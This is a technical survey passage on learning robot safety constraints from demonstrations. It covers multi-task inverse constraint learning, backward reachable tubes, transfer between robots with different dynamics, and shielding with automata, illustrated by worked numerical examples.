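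Changing the representation can make the warning depend less on one room. Feldman and colleagues suggest visual features, because a gate can look much the same wherever it stands, while its coordinates change. Leaving out details never increases the distance $d$ between the old and new stops, but it can remove the details that distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, and the drone then gets many more false alarms.

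## Learning one constraint from demonstrations of many tasks

Unlike labels and stop signals, expert demonstrations contain no examples of unsafe behaviour, so the learner has to infer what is forbidden from what the expert passed up. A single task gives the expert few opportunities to pass anything up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of learning one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. For example, a self-driving car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) developed a general method for this problem and proved conditions under which the learned constraint also holds on unseen tasks.

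### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues treat inverse constraint learning as a game with two players. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current candidate constraint. The constraint player then looks for the constraint that best separates this policy from the expert. Let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected total of a cost function $c$ over a run of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi, r)$ be the same for the known reward $r$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The game is

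$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the cost relative to the reward. Each round has two steps:

1. The policy player trains on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's and falls when it is lower.
2. The constraint player chooses the $c$ with the largest gap $J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)$, summed over all the policies so far, with a penalty that keeps $c$ from jumping around between rounds.

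Suppose a cleaning robot must get from the hall to the kitchen. The route through the stairwell takes 8 steps, but the expert takes a 12-step route through the dining room. The first policy has no constraint and uses the stairwell. The constraint player assigns a high cost to the stairwell because the policy goes there and the expert does not. The best remaining route is then the expert's, and the game can stop. Liu and colleagues' grid example follows the same loop, with the learner repeatedly closing off shortcuts that the expert avoided.

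Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints from these rounds yields a policy on the original task that earns at least as much reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. The term $\bar\epsilon$ measures how much worse the constraint player's choices were, on average, than the best single choice in hindsight, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

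### Why one task forbids too much

In the stairwell example, the method learns a good constraint only if the policy always takes the best route. But common training methods add a bonus for randomness, so the policy occasionally visits every place it can reach, including the bedroom and the garage. The constraint player's best strategy is then to forbid everything the expert did not do. The guarantee for the original task does not prevent this, because the expert's route stays allowed however many harmless places the constraint forbids. The mistake becomes visible only when the robot gets a new task, such as fetching a mop from the garage.

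In the multi-task version, each task has its own known reward, but all tasks share the same environment and constraint. In each round, the algorithm trains one policy per task, then uses the average gap between policies and experts to choose a single constraint for all tasks. The constraint player may only choose constraints that every expert satisfies. For example, if one expert fetches a mop from the garage, the constraint cannot forbid entering the garage.

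### Identifying the constraint exactly

Kim and colleagues give two conditions for a learned constraint to hold on new tasks. One is geometric, and when it is met, the true constraint is completely identified.

We can describe a policy by how often it uses each state-action pair. Its average cost is the sum of these frequencies weighted by each pair's cost, so a limit on average cost is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. An expert who could earn more reward by exceeding the limit is on that boundary. Enough such experts determine the boundary, just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane. Kim and colleagues' lemma requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, so a grid with 25 cells and four moves needs 100. Each expert must be at the cost limit, and none may behave like a mixture of the others.

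The lemma also requires each expert to lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, which means that the expert uses every available state-action pair at least occasionally. This condition suits limits on average cost but cannot hold for an absolute prohibition like "never enter the stairwell", because a safe expert never uses the forbidden pairs. The lemma's equations also leave one number undetermined. Every policy's frequencies add up to the same total, so adding the same amount to the cost of every pair doesn't change the differences in cost between experts. The learner has to work out that amount from the cost limit.

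Kim and colleagues consider identifying the constraint exactly too strong a goal. If new tasks lead the agent to only some states, the learned constraint does not have to be right about the others.

### Being safe on the average new task

The other condition is statistical. Suppose the demonstrated tasks and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. For each candidate constraint $c$, the learner needs to know the expected gap in cost between a policy trained under $c$ and the expert, averaged over all tasks. It can only estimate this from the $K$ tasks it has seen. From the proof of Kim and colleagues' lemma, the estimates for all candidates in a finite set $F$ are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

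$$K \ge \frac{(2T)^2}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2|F|}{\delta}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each run lasts 100 steps, and the cost is 1 for every violating step and 0 for the others. To estimate the gap to within ten violating steps per run with 95% confidence, the learner needs $200 \times \ln 40{,}000$, or about 2,120 tasks.

The main theorem states that, with this many tasks, at least one constraint $c$ from the rounds of the game satisfies

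$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau, c^*) - J(\pi_E^\tau, c^*)\big] \le \bar\epsilon T + 3\epsilon T,$$

where $c^*$ is the true constraint, $\tau$ is a random task and $\pi^\tau$ is the policy trained for it under $c$. The average reward is at most $2\epsilon T$ below the experts'.

In the lemma, $\epsilon$ is an error over a whole run, but the theorem multiplies it by $T$ as if it were an error per step. With $\epsilon = 10$, the term $3\epsilon T$ is 3,000 violating steps in a run of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 30 requires $\epsilon = 0.1$, for which the lemma's formula gives about 21 million tasks. The theorem is still true, but it requires far more tasks than its proof needs. If $\epsilon$ is an error per step throughout, the factor $(2T)^2$ becomes 4, and about 2,120 tasks are enough for the bound of 30.

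Even then, the guarantee covers only an average over tasks. If one new task in 100 led to a violation at every step and the rest led to none, the average would be only one violating step per run. The guarantee doesn't apply to tasks from a different distribution, and it requires the true constraint to be among the candidates. It also assumes that the agent trains a new policy for each new task, so it covers reuse of the constraint but not zero-shot reuse.

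### Ten tasks in an ant maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the game on single tasks with an "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. In one, the ant had to keep its speed below 0.75. The learned constraint could only be a speed limit, and after ten rounds it was within 0.006 of the true limit.

The main experiment used a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The ten tasks had different goals, one in each cell of the rightmost column, and the ant started from either of two corners on the left. Kim and colleagues compared a constraint learned jointly from all ten tasks with one learned from a single task and with two ways of combining ten separately learned constraints. Their printed grids show how many of the 64 open cells each one mistook for wall:

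| Learned constraint | Open cells marked as wall | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| From one task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten separate constraints | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum of ten separate constraints | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| Learned jointly from ten tasks | 0 | 0 of 10 |

All four constraints forbid all 36 wall cells, so they differ only in how much else they forbid unnecessarily. Combining the separate constraints afterwards does not help, because each already forbids places that the other experts use. Policies trained under the joint constraint matched the experts in reward and violations.

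However, the researchers did not test the learned constraint on new tasks. The reported rewards and violations are averages over the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for new tasks here, because with ten tasks and 1,000 candidates, the error per step in the formula above is about 1.5, which is more than the highest possible cost.

The layout of the maze suggests that a held-out test would give mixed results. The lower part of the rightmost column is a dead-end corridor that the ant can enter only from above. If the seventh goal from the top were held out, experts heading for the lower goals would still walk through its cell, so the learner would probably leave it open. No expert would visit the bottom goal's cell if that goal were held out, so the learner might well forbid it.

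### Moving a rule between robots and tasks

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) tested learned constraints on a different task. Their method describes each step of the demonstrations by a few features: the robot's speed, its acceleration and 16 readings of how close it is to hazards. A one-class decision tree, which learns from examples of only one kind, finds the ranges in which a feature's values cluster. It splits the data into those ranges, then repeats this with other features inside each range. The resulting boxes contain the demonstrated behaviour, and the learned constraint forbids everything outside them.

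People can read such a rule as a logical formula. Baert and colleagues questioned one formula, learned from recordings of German motorway traffic, because it in effect forced the car out of the right-hand lane in some situations.

The transfer experiment used two simulated robots, Point and Car (which steers with two separately driven wheels), and two tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a location, and in Push it pushes a box there, avoiding hazards in both cases. Baert and colleagues learned a rule from each combination of robot and task and then trained a new policy under it for every combination. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average true cost:

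| Rule learned from | Point, Goal | Car, Goal | Point, Push | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

Changing the robot but keeping the task worked best, though not always well. With Car's rule for Goal, Point earned almost its usual reward, but its cost was 47% higher. With Point's rule, Car earned only a third of its usual reward.

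Changing the task gave worse results. Rules learned from Goal were too lenient for Push and roughly doubled the cost there. Rules learned from Push were too strict for Goal. They reduced the cost to between 4.5 and 14.4, but the reward fell to almost nothing, and a robot that barely moves also has a low cost. People would want the same rule for both tasks, since both require the robot to avoid hazards, but the learned rules differ because they describe how the demonstrators behaved. For example, the formula from Point's Goal demonstrations includes limits on speed and acceleration that are unrelated to hazards. The Push demonstrations were also poor, since the training algorithm performed poorly on that task even with the true constraint.

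### Allowing only mixtures of the demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) take a more cautious approach in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They ask which other policies must be safe if all the demonstrated ones are, rather than looking for what the experts gave up.

Suppose the only relevant feature is average speed on a stretch of road, and two safe drivers average 40 and 60 km/h. A policy that picks one of the two drivers at random before each trip has an average in between, and it satisfies every limit on average speed that both drivers satisfy. The method therefore allows averages from 40 to 60 km/h. It excludes 30, because the road might have a minimum speed. With several features, let $f(\pi)$ be the list of their expected totals under policy $\pi$. The safe set built from $k$ demonstrated policies is

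$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\ \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i = 1\Big\}.$$

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe if the demonstrations are safe and the true constraints are limits on weighted sums of the features. They also show that no larger set would be safe in every case, because for any policy outside it some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The proof assumes exact feature totals, and estimates from recorded runs add a small error. (Baert and colleagues appeal to the same argument, on the grounds that a union of boxes is convex. This is false in general: a line between the two ends of an L leaves the L. Their tree therefore does not inherit the guarantee.)

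The main advantage is that the learner doesn't need to know any rewards. Recordings of traffic rarely include where each driver was going or what they preferred. Kim and colleagues' game needs this information to distinguish preferences from prohibitions.

Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to replaying old behaviour cannot generalise meaningfully and might do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments partly support this. When they moved the goals, their method was safe but did exactly as well as picking the best of the demonstrated policies. This follows from the geometry of the safe set, because if the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, one of the demonstrations always achieves the highest reward in the set.

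When the features are coarse, a new policy can do more than replay the demonstrations, because it only has to match a mixture of them in its feature totals. In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left or right at a junction, then trained a policy on the held-out task of going straight. It drove safely and did much better than the best of the demonstrated policies. High rewards in the driving experiments required about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the safe set, and the car defaulted to waiting in front of the junction.

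When demonstrations are scarce, an agent using the method of Lindner and colleagues loses reward but stays safe, while the bound of Kim and colleagues becomes weaker for both reward and safety. If the true safe set has 100 corners and the experts are exactly optimal, Lindner and colleagues' bound requires about 15,200 demonstrations for a 95% chance of losing no reward on a new task. This bound also assumes that the new rewards come from the same distribution as the old ones.

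### How a new reward finds the gaps

When an expert avoids an action, that is evidence of a prohibition only if the action would have earned more reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an action would have earned more than the expert's behaviour and an optimal expert never took it, the action must break the constraint. If it would not have earned more, the expert had no reason to take it, whether or not it was safe, so their learner does not prohibit it. They prove that a learned prohibition carries over to a new task for actions that break the constraint and would increase the reward in both tasks. The proof does not cover actions that only the new reward makes attractive.

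Training makes the problem worse because it searches for the highest reward that the learned constraint allows. In the ant maze, the shortest legal path from the top left corner to the top right takes 21 moves, down and around a wall three cells thick. Suppose the learned constraint missed the three wall cells in the top row but was right about the other 97 cells. The path through this gap takes nine moves, so a well-trained policy would walk through the wall on every run. If none of the old tasks began in that corner, training would not have revealed the gap. Kim and colleagues' theorem accounts for this effect because it covers violations by policies trained under the learned constraint, but it applies only to tasks like the old ones.

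If the learned rule is a fixed penalty, a hazard the learner has already found can become worth entering again, as happened with lava on the grid of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. In an example from Yue and colleagues, with numbers added, an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe one earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 reduces the unsafe path to 0.5, so the agent takes the safe one. On a new task, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The unsafe path still earns 1 after the same penalty, so the agent takes it. A cost function with a limit of zero avoids this. Yue and colleagues compared penalties with learned cost functions in four small grid worlds, raising the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and making the agent's movements less predictable. The penalties led to unsafe policies, while violations under the cost functions fell to zero.

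Simplifying a learned rule can also leave gaps in it. To make their formulas easier to read, Baert and colleagues delete the parts that the agent rarely or never violates during training. This is sensible for the original task, but a new reward may lead the agent into a region that the deleted parts ruled out, so anyone who wants to reuse the formula should keep the full version.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that a policy may cross states of doubtful safety because the expected reward there is large. Judging whole runs by their least familiar step, however, makes the agent overly conservative. Their algorithm instead pushes the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state below that of the closest demonstrated one. The agent can then still prefer actions that lead back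 to familiar states.

Another way is to generate unsafe examples. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a model of how the robot moves and use it to simulate small deviations from the demonstrations. If a deviation would have received more reward than the expert did, they treat it as probably forbidden. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 71%, compared with 43% for an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe data. A planner using the learned maps still spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas. Part of this came from cutting corners, which also happened with the true map in three of the mazes. Because the simulated deviations stay close to the demonstrations and are judged by the old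 reward, they cannot identify a hazard that only a new task would make attractive.

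## Why a learned constraint may not fit a robot with different dynamics

Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks assumes that all tasks share one environment, including the way the robot moves. A constraint that works on every task for one robot can still fail on another, even if people want both to follow the same rule. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the states in which failure has already happened. Whether failure is inevitable from a given state depends on the robot's brakes, steering and speed.

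### The wall and the stopping distance

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which harm has already happened, such as those where a vehicle is touching a wall. The backward reachable tube, $\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, contains the failure set and all the states from which a given vehicle can no longer be guaranteed to avoid it.

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall with speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so it is in the tube if the wall is closer than that. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m and a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m:

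| Speed | Distance to wall | In the failure set? | In the car's tube? | In the truck's tube? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 60 m | no | no | no |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | no | no | yes |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | no | yes | yes |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | no | no | yes |

The tube differs from the bad prefixes that define a safety property. A run that ends with the truck 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s is not a bad prefix of "never hit the wall", because the rule allows a continuation in which the truck stops in time, even though the truck can't produce it.

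If wind or slippery ground can push the vehicle around, engineers compute the tube as a game between the controls and the disturbance. Let $h(s)$ be the signed distance from state $s$ to the failure set, negative inside the set. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest $h$ the vehicle will reach under the best steering and the worst disturbance. The tube is the set where $V(s) < 0$. For the truck at 40 m, $V = 40 - 50 = -10$.

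### Why safe demonstrations cannot separate the two sets

An expert who earns as much reward as possible without ever touching the wall also stays out of the tube, because a run that enters the tube ends at the wall. An expert who avoids the whole tube also avoids the failure set, which lies inside it. Qadri and colleagues conclude in a lemma that the instructions "avoid $\mathcal{F}$" and "avoid $\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$" have exactly the same optimal policies. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot reveal which of the two the expert had in mind, no matter how many there are.

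The lemma applies only when failure is strictly prohibited. Under a soft constraint, which tolerates some failures, an expert may sometimes find it worthwhile to enter the tube.

The main theorem establishes which of the two sets the learner returns. It concerns the game between a policy and a constraint, with a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation) in the objectives of both the learner and the expert. In the first round there is no constraint, so the learner's policy visits every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint that best separates the two gives each state the score

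$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits the state. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 4%, the score is −0.7. If the expert spends only 0.01% of its time there, the score is 5.3. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite, and this happens exactly in the tube.

The proof assumes a perfect optimiser and exact visit frequencies, which would take unlimited data to measure. It also assumes that the expert visits every safe state. Otherwise the learner would forbid harmless places that the expert had no reason to visit, like the garage in the stairwell example. Even an expert who tries to visit every safe state cannot reach a safe courtyard whose only entrance is through a forbidden area, so the learner would forbid the courtyard too.

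Real experts' habits become part of the learned set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the theorem to train safety filters, which correct a standard controller's actions only when necessary. In four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, filters trained on the learned constraint did about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels. But if the expert departs from the standard controller for reasons other than safety, the learner also marks as unsafe the states that the expert skipped. For example, a truck driver traveling at 20 m/s who always starts braking 70 m from the wall would teach a limit of 70 m, although the truck needs only 50 m to stop and the other 20 m is habit.

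### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars move forwards at 0.6 by default. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while the sluggish car is limited to 0.7 for both. A disturbance can push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis.

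The tubes differ because the two cars reverse at different speeds. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest possible push of about 0.85, so it can back away from an obstacle in front of it. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so it needs enough room to turn and drive off.

The researchers trained an expert for each car and collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on each set and separately computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million cells. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, and the sluggish car's learned constraint was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since each extra task requires training another policy.

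For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments also used agile systems, which gave the impression that the algorithms recover the failure set.

They conclude that neither car can adopt the other's constraint unchanged. The agile car's constraint allows states from which the sluggish car cannot escape, and the sluggish car's constraint would force the agile one to take needless detours. They infer this from the shapes of the two sets and give no crash rates for cars trained under the other car's constraint.

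In the braking example, a truck that follows the car's constraint starts braking 25 m from the wall and hits it at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). A car that follows the truck's constraint is limited to 14 m/s at the same distance, although 20 m/s would be safe. Baert and colleagues' robots showed both kinds of error when they swapped constraints for the same task. Point became less safe, and Car earned much less reward.

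For a robot with the same dynamics, learning the tube is an advantage. A policy trained with only the failure set is penalized when it crashes, and the learning algorithm then has to determine which earlier action caused the crash. A policy trained with the tube is penalized as soon as it can no longer avoid crashing. Qadri and colleagues therefore expect policy search to need fewer samples, though they did not measure this. They also see inverse constraint learning as a way to compute tubes when nobody can write down the failure set.

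### Separating the rule from the robot

As one remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. Suppose the learner in the braking example can use only the distance to the wall and not the speed. A car that brakes from 20 m/s and stops just short of the wall passes through every distance on the way, so the learner has to allow them all. Only the wall, the true failure set, remains forbidden. Chirra and colleagues did something similar when they moved a cost function from Point to the four-legged Doggo. The function used only readings about goals, boundaries and obstacles. The drawback is that a learner without a speed feature cannot represent rules about speed, such as a limit near a school.

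They also suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. If the constraints are learned correctly, this intersection always contains the failure set, but it can be much larger. For the car and the truck, it is the car's tube, so the truck's demonstrations add nothing. The method works better when robots have different strengths, such as when one brakes well and another turns well. It also accumulates mistakes, because a state drops out of the intersection if even one learner wrongly allows it. If each of five learners independently misses 2% of the failure set, the intersection misses almost 10%.

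If a designer can compute tubes for the new robot, the direction of transfer matters. Treating the car's tube as the failure set and computing the truck's tube around it gives exactly the truck's true tube. A truck that starts braking 50 m from the wall has slowed to 14 m/s at 25 m, and at that speed the car's tube begins only 12.5 m from the wall. The truck stays outside the car's tube until it stops. The same argument works whenever the new robot's tube contains the old one's. In the opposite direction, from truck to car, the calculation just returns the truck's tube, because the car can do everything the truck can and so can always stay outside it. Demonstrations from the most agile robot available are therefore the most reusable, provided they cover enough of the safe states.

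Chou, Berenson and Ozay's *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* deals with the ambiguity by identifying only the cells that must be unsafe. The method uses the demonstrator's known dynamics to sample runs that the robot could have produced at a lower cost than the demonstration. Each of these runs must break the rule somewhere. The method marks a cell as certainly unsafe only if the cell is unsafe under every explanation that fits the data. The true failure set is one of those explanations, so the marked cells lie inside it, as long as the unsafe region is at least as thick as the distance the robot can cover in one time step.

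The method may identify very little of the unsafe region, because it can guarantee that a cell is unsafe only if the cell lies within one step of the region's edge. On a 5-by-5 grid with four demonstrations, the sampled runs reduced the number of possible unsafe sets from 256 to three, but no further demonstration could have distinguished those three. For a simulated car that moves in continuous time, the guarantee also allows an error margin of roughly the distance the car can travel in a sampled run, and these runs lasted up to 14.1 seconds.

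Errors in the dynamics model can also end up in the constraint. Zhang and colleagues first learn how the robot moves and then infer the constraint, and they analyse how sensitive the result is to model errors when the form of the constraint is known. For instance, if the model assumes that the car brakes at 10 m/s² when it actually brakes at 8 m/s², it predicts that the driver will start braking 20 m from the wall. The driver starts at 25 m, so the inferred constraint includes a forbidden zone extending 5 m in front of the wall.

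Yue and colleagues give a bound on how much performance a learned cost function can lose when the dynamics change but the true constraint stays the same. In simplified form, the loss is at most proportional to the larger of two terms. One depends on how well the learned cost function works with the new reward under the old dynamics. The other is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where $d$ measures the error in the learned cost function and $\theta$ is an angle that measures how far apart the old and new dynamics are. If the dynamics are the same, $\theta$ is zero and the term disappears. At 30 degrees, it reaches a quarter of its maximum. The bound requires every policy to visit each safe state with some minimum frequency, and it limits the loss of performance rather than the number of violations.

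Another approach is to prepare for a mismatch during learning. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that differences between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its algorithm trains the policy against an opponent that simulates errors in the dynamics, then adjusts the constraint until the policy matches the demonstrations. This protects only against errors the opponent can simulate. For example, an opponent that can weaken the car's brakes by a tenth does not prepare the constraint for a truck whose brakes are half as strong.

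### What crash labels and early stops teach

Human labels can include examples of failure, so in principle they can separate the failure set from the tube. A person who marks the exact step at which each collision happens teaches the learner the failure set, and those marks are valid for both the car and the truck.

A single label for the whole run doesn't distinguish the crash from the states in the tube that lead to it. If runs last long enough, every run that enters the tube ends in a crash, so no safe run contains a state from the tube. Such a state therefore has $g = 0$ in Chirra and colleagues' formula $g/(g+b)$ and gets the same score as the crash. As a result, a person who judges only whether the vehicle crashed can teach the tube of that particular vehicle.

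People who stop a robot early teach it something close to a tube, but that tube depends on how they think the robot moves. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a supervisor has a rough idea of the robot's motion and intervenes when the robot reaches the edge of the tube this idea implies, plus a margin. To infer what a person believes, the algorithm computes the value function $V$ for a range of possible turning rates. For the turning rate the person believes, $V$ should be about the same at all their stops, so the algorithm picks the rate for which these values vary least.

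In a user study, participants drove a simulated robot for a minute, then watched it approach obstacles and decided when to stop it. Of the 440 stops, 397 came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle by itself. The algorithm inferred a maximum turning rate of 0.75 from one person's stops, when the true value was 1. At the robot's speed of 3, this means the person stopped it as if its tightest turn had a radius of 4 instead of 3.

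The participants then supervised teams of robots that sometimes failed to detect obstacles. When the robots kept to the safe set learned from each participant's stops, the average number of unnecessary interventions per trial fell from 12.5 to 7.3. Doubling the size of the obstacles in the robots' calculations reduced it to 4.7, which was not significantly different from the result with the learned sets. The researchers excluded people whose stops implied that they overestimated the robot's agility, so the results do not cover the more dangerous mistake. Someone who thinks the truck brakes at 5 m/s² would start braking 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, 10 m too late.

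McPherson and colleagues knew where the obstacles were and inferred what people believed about the dynamics. To reuse a rule on another robot, the learner has to infer the forbidden zone as well. A single stop cannot separate the two. If someone stops a vehicle 50 m from a wall at 20 m/s, they may think that it brakes at 4 m/s² and must not touch the wall. Or they may think that it brakes at 8 m/s² and must stay 25 m away. A stop at a different speed would settle the question, because at 10 m/s the first belief leads to a stop at 12.5 m and the second to one at about 31 m. In general, the stopping distance is

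$$d = m + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $m$ is the depth of the forbidden zone, including any margin, and $b$ is the braking rate the person imagines. Only $m$ should carry over to the next vehicle. If people also allow for their own reaction time, this adds a term proportional to $v$, so the learner needs stops at three or more speeds.

### Rules about events

An automaton that reads the event "collision" needs only two states, and these are the same for the car and the truck. But the definition of an event can depend on the old robot's dynamics. Suppose the rule uses the event "too close", and the event labeller reports it at 25 m, which is the car's stopping distance at 20 m/s. The truck needs more distance to stop, so the warning comes too late.

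Rules about deliberate actions avoid most of this problem. A wet robot can usually avoid recharging until the moment it connects to the charger, so its tube is hardly larger than the failure set. This holds for both fast and slow robots, unless the robot is sliding down a ramp towards the charger.

*ILCL* (2025) describes a rule about contact that carried over from simulation to a physical robot. The algorithm used simulated demonstrations to learn a temporal-logic constraint that requires stable contact. In a qualitative test, a real robot then used a policy trained to obey this constraint to put a peg into a shallow hole at slopes of −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The policy chose a movement five times a second, and a separate controller running 1,000 times a second carried it out.

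The new agent still has to work out when a collision becomes inevitable. When the truck is 40 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the automaton for "never collide" is still in its accepting state, so a controller that checked only the automaton would not brake.

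## Enforcing an automaton on a new task without training

If the learned automaton is correct and the new task shares its rule, three of the five conditions for zero-shot reuse remain: the labeller must recognise the events, the agent must have a means of complying, and it must be possible to do the task without breaking the rule. The means of complying can come from a model of the new environment, which lets a program compute the safe actions, or from skills the agent learned on earlier tasks.

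### Combining the rule, the task and the map

Like Watanabe and colleagues' planner, the product construction pairs the robot's location with an automaton's state, but here there are two automata. Each state of the product is a triple $(s, q, p)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment, $q$ the state of the safety automaton and $p$ the state of a second automaton that tracks the task. When an action takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$, the labeller reports the events $L(s')$, and both automata read them:

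$$(s, q, p) \to \big(s',\ \delta(q, L(s')),\ \delta_{\text{task}}(p, L(s'))\big).$$

A run breaks the rule exactly when it reaches a triple in which $q$ is the violated state.

Suppose the wet robot moves to a building with seven tiles:

```
start - puddle - landing - upper ramp - lower ramp - charger
                    |
                  dryer
```

The ramp is slippery, so on either of its tiles the robot may slide one tile towards the charger, whatever it tries to do. Everywhere else it can stay put or move to a neighbouring tile. Charging begins as soon as the robot touches the charger, and the run then ends. The task is to recharge, so the task automaton has two states, "not charged" and "charged". The product has $7 \times 3 \times 2 = 42$ states, but a robot that starts dry can reach only 12 of them. For example, it can never be dry in the puddle.

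### Finding the safe actions by hand

Könighofer and colleagues describe how to find the safe actions by solving a safety game, in which the robot picks an action and the environment, its opponent, then picks the worst possible outcome. The algorithm first removes every state that violates the rule. It then removes every state from which every action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The removed states form a backward reachable tube, except that each state includes the automaton's memory as well as the robot's position.

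For the wet robot, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. It removes the charger with the automaton in "violated".
2. It removes the lower ramp with the robot wet, because the robot may slide into the charger whatever it does.
3. It removes the upper ramp with the robot wet, because the robot may slide to the lower ramp.
4. It keeps the landing with the robot wet. Stepping onto the ramp would now lead to a removed state, but the robot can also stay, return to the puddle or go to the dryer. Nothing else changes, so the algorithm stops.

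The shield blocks every action that could lead from a remaining state to a removed one. On this map, the only such action is stepping onto the ramp while wet.

The task automaton did not affect which states the algorithm removed. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a designer can leave features like the goal's position out of the shield's model, which makes the model much smaller. The same shield then works for every task in the building. Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

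A shield doesn't do the task, so a planner searches the remaining states for a path that gets the robot to "charged". The path it finds takes seven moves: puddle, landing, dryer, landing, upper ramp, lower ramp, charger. Without the rule, the shortest path takes five. Planning requires only the map, the two automata and a labeller, with no training or new feedback.

A shield can also restrict a policy that the robot learned elsewhere. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. The resulting behavior is safe but may not be useful. For example, if a robot trained to head straight for the nearest charger tries to step from the landing onto the ramp, the shield blocks the step. If the policy ranks waiting second, the robot waits there indefinitely.

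### The same building without a dryer

If someone takes the dryer away, the safety game removes the same three states and the shield blocks the same action. Every remaining state still has a permitted action, so the game does not detect that the robot can no longer do its task. The robot can safely reach only four states from the start (dry at the start, wet in the puddle, wet at the start and wet on the landing), and none of them leads to "charged" without a violation.

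The planner detects this conflict once it has searched those four states. A learning agent with a shield but no planner would miss it and move between the start and the landing without collecting any reward, and its designer might conclude that it needed more training.

If the robot is already wet on the ramp when the shield takes over, however, no action is safe and no shield exists. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements, if possible, or defining a fallback such as braking or landing. Without the dryer, the robot has no reason to lower the requirements by itself. It can wait on the landing and report that it cannot follow both the instruction and the rule on this map.

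### What the guarantee depends on

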